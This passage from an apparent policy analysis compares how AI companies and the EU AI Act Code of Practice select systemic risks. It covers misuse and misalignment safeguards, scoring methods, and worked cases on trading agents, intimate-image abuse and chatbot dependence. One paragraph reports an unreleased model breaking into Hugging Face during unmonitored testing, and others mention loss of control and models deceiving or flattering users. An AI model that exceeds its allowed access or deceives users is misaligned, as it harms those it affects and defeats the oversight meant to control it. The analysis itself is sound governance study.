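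The policies were weaker on unknown risks. Anthropic's policy specified no measures for finding new kinds of risk before release, although the company used adversarial testing and paid outsiders to report flaws. Those methods are good at finding new ways around a known safeguard but less likely to reveal a type of harm nobody has considered. Meta had the most specific procedure, in which experts meet to propose new catastrophic outcomes and the company designs tests for them. Google DeepMind promised to keep looking for new areas of risk.

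The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't publish their full risk models or the scenarios behind them. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of a biological attack, but it is harder to justify for scenarios about biased recruitment or emotional dependence, because publishing those would give an attacker little help.

The comparison covers companies' written policies, not whether they followed them, and such comparisons quickly become outdated. It lists cyber risks and chemical and biological weapons as Meta's most urgent concerns, but within five months Meta had added loss of control. The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI likewise describe their 2025 policies. The comparison also shortens Meta's final criterion to "irreparable", which leaves out harms that qualify because they are immediate.

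### Misuse and misalignment

OpenAI separates misuse from misalignment when it chooses safeguards, not when it chooses which risks to track. To guard against malicious users, it can monitor use, restrict access to trusted customers or train the model to refuse harmful requests. For misalignment, it can try to show that the model follows instructions reliably, can't act alone or has no access to the means of doing harm. One capability may need both kinds of safeguard. For example, a model at the High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before external release and against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, keeps the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

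The Hugging Face incident shows why the second kind matters even before a model has customers. According to Constantin, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, while the company wasn't monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Reserving strict treatment for the most dangerous models works only if they are recognised in time.

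The other companies build the distinction into their lists of risks. Meta expects cyber and weapons disasters to come mainly from people misusing a released model, while loss of control could happen with any kind of deployment, including use by its own staff. Google DeepMind gave misalignment its own category. xAI separated malicious use from loss of control, and looked at both dangerous abilities and worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users. Anthropic listed capabilities, so one entry could cover a human attacker or a model acting alone.

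AI companies give less attention to ordinary accidents, such as a bad demand forecast that leads to a blackout. OpenAI calls malicious users and misaligned models "two of the main ways" harm can happen, which allows for others, but its framework describes safeguards only for those two.

### Risks that companies dropped or left out

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and removed it in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence campaigns.

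In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". He pointed to the highest level in the old framework, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act. He argued that a model with that ability could plausibly do severe harm, and that OpenAI didn't explain why it couldn't.

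The company's argument is even weaker under the EU rules. If a harm is so widespread that only society as a whole can deal with it, that is a reason to consider it systemic. The Code settled the question three months later by listing harmful manipulation as one of the four specified systemic risks.

Anthropic had also left persuasion out of its commitments, saying the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". This is a more modest reason, because it concerns the state of the evidence rather than the size of the harm. But a company that leaves out poorly understood risks needs a plan for understanding them. Google DeepMind had included harmful manipulation by September 2025, which suggests that the uncertainty need not prevent a company from tracking the risk.

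Companies have treated nuclear and radiological weapons similarly. OpenAI moved them to its Research Categories because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and nuclear material is very hard to obtain. Meta lists them as an emerging area and describes access to materials as a strong bottleneck. This bottleneck is a good reason to estimate a low probability of an AI-assisted nuclear attack, but the Code doesn't allow a signatory to leave nuclear weapons off its list for that reason.

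Companies' reasons for leaving risks out can also be temporary. Meta kept loss of control off its main list until 2026, when it added a narrower version limited to failures it could test for. Meta still says the study of such scenarios is at an early stage.

### What companies disclose under the EU Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarises the framework the company maintains under the Code. It also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. When it appeared, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has separate documents for its own priorities and its legal duties.

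The legal document and the Preparedness Framework set very different thresholds for severity. The legal document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A disaster that killed 500 people would exceed that threshold but fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. The single-incident condition suits explosions and cyberattacks better than discrimination spread across a million separate decisions. OpenAI introduces these figures with "including", so they don't rule out other kinds of harm. The document mentions some, such as election interference and damage to democratic processes, but doesn't say how severe they would have to be.

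The summary's only categories are the four specified risks. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside experts, but gives no selection criteria and lists no risks it rejected. A reader can't tell whether the company examined discrimination, emotional dependence and concentration of power and found they weren't systemic, or didn't examine them. The full framework and the Model Reports that go to the AI Office may contain the answer.

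Coverage is uneven even among the four specified risks. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It gives none for harmful manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory", although the Code requires tiers for all four. The full framework might contain manipulation tiers that the summary omits, but that seems unlikely, because OpenAI says it estimates probability and severity for the other three risks and is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

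OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. It may be right, since these campaigns depend on thousands of accounts and real audiences, which are hard to reproduce in a test. But this argument is about how to reduce the risk, and the Code still requires an assessment before release.

The evaluation organisation METR gives more detail in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary company. The company always selects the four specified risks. It chooses others after considering several factors, including speed, how easily people could repair the damage, and whether the damage could cascade, but no single factor can rule a risk out. In a November 2025 revision, METR added the potential to spread along the value chain, which brought the factors closer to Article 3(65).

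The imaginary company also publishes the risks it considered, with its "reasons for including or excluding them", in the document that accompanies each model. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't represent METR's recommendations. Still, a real provider could adopt this practice with little effort. If it briefly explained why it excluded emotional dependence, for example, researchers with contrary evidence could challenge the decision before the harm had spread.

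## Weighing the criteria together: methods and three worked cases

A provider that explains why it left a risk off its list needs a consistent way to get from its findings to that decision. It could check the legal conditions first and use judgement for the rest, require a risk to meet every criterion, add up points across the criteria, or estimate probability and severity from scenarios. The Code doesn't prescribe any of these methods for identifying systemic risks, and they can give different answers about the same risk.

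### Legal conditions first, judgement after

The method that best fits the Code's text starts with the three conditions in Article 3(65). A risk that clearly fails any one of them isn't systemic. If it's unclear whether a risk meets a condition, the provider treats everything else it knows about the risk, including speed, novelty, intent and source, as evidence about that condition. Permanent damage, for example, is evidence that an impact is significant.

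The strength of this method is that speed and novelty cannot make up for a missing legal condition. Its weakness is the discretion it leaves. Carey describes systemic risk under the Act as a "flexible yet uncertain legal category", and a company that wanted to list few systemic risks could find some doubt about almost any condition.

### Requiring a risk to meet every criterion

OpenAI and Meta use lists like this to choose which risks to track. Outsiders can check the answers one by one, and a company can't quietly use a strong answer on one criterion to excuse a weak one on another.

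When a risk must meet every criterion, each extra criterion adds another chance of excluding it by mistake. Suppose assessors judge each of five criteria correctly nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent. They will wrongly exclude a risk that meets all five about 41 per cent of the time, but wrongly include a risk that fails one of them only about 7 per cent of the time.

The Code's three essential conditions have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a risk that meets all three would pass only 73 per cent of the time. A provider can't drop a legal condition, but it can avoid adding more and can investigate a doubtful failure before treating it as final.

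### Adding up points

Many organisations rate each risk from 1 to 5 on several scales and add the ratings. This is quick, and it makes assessors look at every criterion for every risk. But someone has to choose how much weight each scale gets, and that choice can decide the result.

Suppose risk A is a sudden failure that a few people could trigger and engineers could soon repair. Risk B is a slow, permanent loss of skills that spreads from one industry to the next.

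| | Speed | Irreversibility | Cascading | Asymmetry | Total | Total if speed counts double | Total if irreversibility counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Risk B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 14 | 18 |

If the provider lists every risk with at least 16 points, doubling the weight on speed puts only A on the list, and doubling the weight on irreversibility puts only B on it. With equal weights, neither qualifies. Multiplying the ratings doesn't separate them, because both products are 50. Nothing in the Act or the Code supports one set of weights over another, so a provider that chose its weights after seeing the candidate risks could get the list it wanted.

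The ratings also put risks in order without measuring how far apart they are. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, which examines a scoring method used in healthcare, explains that a rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2 but does not necessarily mean twice as much. In the table, moving from 4 to 5 on speed might mean minutes instead of hours, while the same step on cascading might mean one more industry. Adding the two ratings makes sense only if those steps matter equally, and nobody has shown that they do.

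Risk matrices, which are grids that combine a frequency rating with a severity rating, have the same problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) compares a fuel leak that spills about 28 grams five times an hour with one that spills 4.5 kilograms once a week. A US military matrix rates the frequent leak as a medium risk and the weekly one as high, even though the frequent leak spills about 24 kilograms a week, more than five times as much.

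Such errors can be common. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. AI risks may well follow that pattern, since fraud is common and engineered epidemics would be rare and enormous.

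Six years after Cox's warning, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little sign that public health researchers had acted on it. Scales with very wide levels are also still used for AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of AI risks on a five-level scale, where "severe" covers roughly a hundred to a million deaths. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years, but Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the scale could move some risks across that threshold.

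Researchers disagree about what to do with matrices. Krisper would replace them with fully quantitative methods. Cox recommends using them cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* is more favourable and accepts a matrix designed for a particular assessment, if assessors apply it consistently and openly and it suits the way the harm would happen.

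Providers often lack the data for good numbers on AI risks, so dropping scores would often leave them with nothing. Samwald and colleagues allow risk scores and matrices when a provider estimates a risk it has already identified. One of their examples is a matrix with percentages on one side and euros of damage on the other, which is better because its levels refer to real quantities. Before estimating risks, a provider can reasonably use points to decide which of 80 candidates to examine first. It shouldn't use them to decide which candidates are systemic, because a high score for speed could then hide that a candidate fails a legal condition.

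### Estimating probability and severity from scenarios

Since the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, estimating both is the most direct approach. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can measure.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI.
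4. Choose indicators of what the AI can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how much those scores would change each part.
6. Combine the estimates, using a computer to draw many possible values for each part.

The yearly loss from a criminal scheme can be estimated by multiplying the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose 40 groups using older models each run five fraud campaigns a year, 20 per cent of the campaigns succeed, and each success costs victims €2 million. The yearly loss is €80 million. If 60 groups using a frontier model each run ten campaigns a year and 30 per cent succeed, the loss rises to €360 million. In this invented example, the extra campaigns add more to the loss than the higher success rate does, so a provider would learn more from studying automation than from testing how persuasive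 each message is.

Under the AI Act, a provider would have to use less advanced models as the baseline in the third step, for the same reason as with the companies' "net new" tests.

The arithmetic can also be badly wrong if the parts depend on each other. If an attack has two steps and each succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time when the steps are independent. If the groups that manage one step always manage the other, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Going from five parts to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45.

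Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, also find no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, which the Code requires providers to use. Their work concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and some forms of loss of control. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover all four specified risks but don't claim that it suits more diffuse risks, such as labour market disruption. The method is therefore more developed for risks that the Code already classes as systemic than for those a provider has to judge itself.

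Rough scenarios are still useful there, because writing out the steps shows which assumptions matter and where evidence is missing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. Those requirements concern safe design and not legal classification, so the parallel is loose, but a similar combination would work well here. The provider would decide by the three legal conditions and use scenarios to gather evidence on any that were in doubt.

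### Counting the same fact twice

Under any method, a provider can exaggerate a risk by counting one fact under two headings. Suppose one fraud scheme steals €1 million a day and another steals €10 million a day. If the police need 30 days to stop either, the losses are €30 million and €300 million. The second scheme's losses are ten times as large because it steals money faster, so a provider that scores severity by losses and then adds points for speed counts the same difference twice.

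Speed would still need to be weighed separately if the severity estimate had left it out, for example by assuming that the police stop every scheme after €30 million. Speed can also affect the choice of safeguards without being counted twice, because choosing safeguards is a separate decision.

The number of users is also easy to count more than once. It can appear as a source of risk, as evidence that the risk is reach-dependent and as a reason why the impact is significant. Krisper points out that two strongly correlated factors provide no more information than one. The provider can check for this by changing one fact, such as the number of users, and seeing how many ratings change. If three ratings rise, the provider should decide which one the fact belongs to.

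The three risks below are not among the four specified ones, so a signatory would have to assess each under Measure 2.1. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

### Trading agents that all sell at once

Suppose 60 investment firms run trading agents built on the same frontier model. Bad news arrives, the agents interpret it the same way, and they all sell. The model's provider would put this on its initial list as a risk to economic security, which is one of the Code's examples.

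Specificity is the hardest condition to establish, because automated selling is older than language models. A fairly simple program helped set off the crash of May 2010. The provider therefore has to find out whether advanced models make such a crash significantly more likely or more damaging.

Suppose firms let agents built on older models manage €5 billion and agents built on the newest model manage €50 billion, because only the newest can read company accounts and act on them without supervision. If the agents sell a tenth of their holdings within minutes, the older ones sell €0.5 billion and the newer ones €5 billion. A market that can absorb €1 billion of sales in that time could handle the first amount but not the second, so the risk meets the condition. It probably wouldn't if firms had let the older agents manage as much money.

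The other conditions are easier to establish. A crash affects the Union market even if "market" refers only to commercial interests, and the model's way of interpreting news spreads to every agent built on it. Recital 110 of the Act also mentions events that set off a chain reaction across an entire area of activity.

The main source of risk is the firms' reliance on one model. If the firms were split evenly among six models and only one misread the news, sales would be about €0.8 billion, which the market could absorb. But Hacker and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can fail together, so using six models might reduce sales by less than this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code also lists adaptive learning as a source of risk. Agents that adjust to one another's trades could become more alike after the provider has tested them.

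A crash could happen without anyone intending it, but someone who worked out how the model reacts could also publish a false story and bet on the fall. The provider should therefore test for deliberate triggers as well as ordinary bad news. Market crashes aren't a new harm, but agents that respond to the meaning of a text may behave differently from programs that respond to prices and volumes. This makes past crashes an imperfect guide to how often such agents would cause one.

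The harm would arrive within minutes. The provider can take into account existing automatic pauses in trading, because they are already part of the market rather than a safeguard the provider has promised to add. It should also consider that the market might recover quickly, as it did in 2010.

A survey of experts by Saeri and colleagues gives some support for taking the risk seriously. The experts judged finance to be among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, along with information and national security. But they were thinking partly of fraud and security flaws, so this is only weak evidence about herding by trading agents.

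Reasonable assessors would disagree mainly about why firms hand over control. One might blame competition and weak market rules, which would have the same effect with an older model. Another might say that firms would never have let an older model trade unsupervised. The provider could get better evidence by giving the same news to 60 copies of each model, with a different customer's instructions for each copy. If 55 copies of the new model sell but only 35 of the old one do, the new model makes herding worse even when firms trust both with the same amount of money.

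A provider whose customers already let agents place large orders without approval should probably class this risk as systemic. If customers use the model only to draft research notes, the provider could choose not to class the risk as systemic for now and check regularly whether how they use the model has changed.

### Mass production of non-consensual intimate images

The Code names non-consensual intimate images among the risks a provider should consider, and there is evidence of harm. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification", in which image models turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images in large numbers on the social network X.

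The nudification evidence counts against specificity, because the models involved weren't at the frontier. The Grok case is harder to interpret. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to use older tools and each makes 20 images a month, or 200,000 in total. A social network then adds a frontier chatbot, and 100,000 people each make 20 images a month, or 2 million in total. The harm has grown tenfold, but this could be because the model is better or because millions of people can now reach it with one click.

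To separate these causes, the provider can ask how many images users would have made if the network had added an older model with the same safeguards. If they would still have made 1.8 million, the newer model's capabilities explain little of the increase, and the risk probably isn't systemic when judged by comparing levels of risk. If they would have made only 300,000 because the older model was awkward to use, capabilities explain most of the increase. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok as an example of a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform, which suggests that distribution was at least part of the cause.

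Assessors could also disagree about the impact on the Union market, since economic effects such as lost work or victims' legal costs might be too small to count on the narrow reading. They are less likely to disagree about propagation, since any app built on the model could offer the same ability.

The sources of the risk include image editing, weak safeguards and easy access. Users normally know that the person in the picture hasn't agreed, and some will keep rewording a request until it works, so the provider needs adversarial tests. A user's belief that the image is a joke doesn't reduce the harm to the victim. Lack of novelty is no reason to remove the harm from the list.

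Speed and irreversibility would both get high scores. The model makes an image in seconds, and others can copy it before the victim knows it exists. These facts help show that the impact is significant, but not that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. A points system could easily hide this, because two scores of 5 would probably lift the total above any threshold.

Other laws complicate the decision without settling it. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images should reduce the harm, but it doesn't change the definition of systemic risk. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests presuming that a model built into one of the largest platforms meets the corresponding duties under the Act, because the Digital Services Act already requires the platform to manage its risks. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. A company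 that owns both the model and the platform might rely on this presumption, but Hacker and colleagues argue that it works only if the company assesses the effects of the two together.

On the level reading, this is the weakest of the three candidates unless the provider finds that its model's abilities account for much of the harm. The politicians who negotiated the Act would probably still list it, because they reject a separate specificity test. The definition could exclude this harm even though it is so well documented, which is a good argument for changing the definition, as Hacker and colleagues propose.

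### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people may come to rely on a chatbot for company, withdraw from friends and family, and become ill or more distressed. The provider would list this as a risk to public mental health.

A much simpler chatbot can also attract devoted users, so specificity is again in doubt. Newer models might increase dependence because they can remember months of conversation, speak naturally and respond to a user's mood. Suppose 10 million people in the EU use companion apps, and 0.2 per cent of them suffer serious harm with an older model but 0.5 per cent with a newer one. The number harmed would rise from 20,000 to 50,000, which would be a strong case for specificity.

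Showing such a difference would be difficult. Comparing existing users isn't enough, because lonely people may choose the more engaging chatbot. A trial could randomly assign people to the older or newer model. But with 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect two cases of serious harm in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, they would need to follow about 6,000 people in each group for months.

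Expert rankings are inconclusive here. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the nearest category, "overreliance and unsafe use", came eighth out of 24 when experts chose their three greatest concerns but only twentieth by severity. This may be because all the experts chose concerns, while only those with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity, or because the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. A provider could cite whichever ranking supported the answer it preferred.

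An effect on the health of 30,000 more people could be significant, though the Act sets no threshold. The provider could count treatment and lost working days under the narrow reading of "market". The risk can spread along the value chain if many companies build companion apps on the same model.

The risk comes partly from the provider and partly from those companies. The model may tend to flatter users, but the companion company chooses the character's personality and how much it remembers, and may advertise to teenagers. That company may want longer conversations without wanting anyone to become ill. If it were deliberately exploiting users' attachment to change their behaviour on a large scale, the provider would also have to consider the specified risk of harmful manipulation.

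Dependence is a familiar problem, but there is little evidence on the long-term effects of this form of it. The harm develops over months, often at home where nobody else notices. Uuk and colleagues include lasting damage to human relationships among the systemic risks they found in the academic literature, but they didn't assess how plausible that risk was.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Slow onset makes the dilemma easier to manage if the provider starts measuring now. Samwald and colleagues suggest surveys, interviews and consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. These would suit this risk better than another capability test.

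Assessors might also disagree about whether to subtract benefits from harms. It would be better to record the harm in full when identifying the risk and consider any benefits separately, because Article 3(65) refers to negative effects. If 200,000 users feel less lonely and 50,000 others are seriously harmed, an assessor who subtracts the benefits might find little net damage to public health, even though the benefits don't reach the people who were harmed.

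A provider with many companion-app users and signs that newer models increase dependence should probably class dependence as a systemic risk while it gathers better evidence. The Code's principle of proportionality allows less detailed scrutiny for smaller risks, so wrongly including one need not create much extra work. If the provider wrongly leaves the risk out, the Code won't require the tests that might reveal the mistake. A provider could use this argument to include almost any risk, so there should at least be some evidence that advanced capabilities make the harm worse.

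### What the provider should write down

The Model Report must describe how the provider identified systemic risks and explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. Samwald and colleagues let a provider keep its other records in several places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. A provider would be wiser to write a short, dated record when it makes each decision, because reasons reconstructed a year later tend to fit whatever it decided.

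A record for the trading risk might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| How the harm would happen | Agents at many firms interpret news alike, sell together and cause a crash |
| The model used for comparison | A less advanced model released 18 months earlier, with the same tools |
| Evidence for each legal condition | Money under the agents' control, how often copies make the same decision, and the number of trading products built on the model |
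| The interpretation that decides the result | Systemic if the provider compares levels of risk, but not if weaker models must pose no such risk at all |
| Where each fact counts | The estimated loss already includes the speed of selling, so speed earns no extra points |
| Disagreements | One assessor thinks firms would trust an older model with as much money |
| What would reopen the decision | Agents control twice as much money, or an automatic pause narrowly prevents a crash |

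The entry on disagreements is more informative if assessors form their views separately. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's responses and may then revise their own. A company could do this with six people in an afternoon. It should keep both the first and final ratings, because a decision that began with a three-to-three split should be reviewed sooner than a unanimous one.

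The AI Office could use these records to compare providers. If two providers reached opposite conclusions about companion chatbots, it could check whether they had different evidence, used different older models for comparison or interpreted "specific" differently. It could ask for more tests to resolve a disagreement about evidence, but a disagreement about what the Act means would need guidance that applied to every provider.
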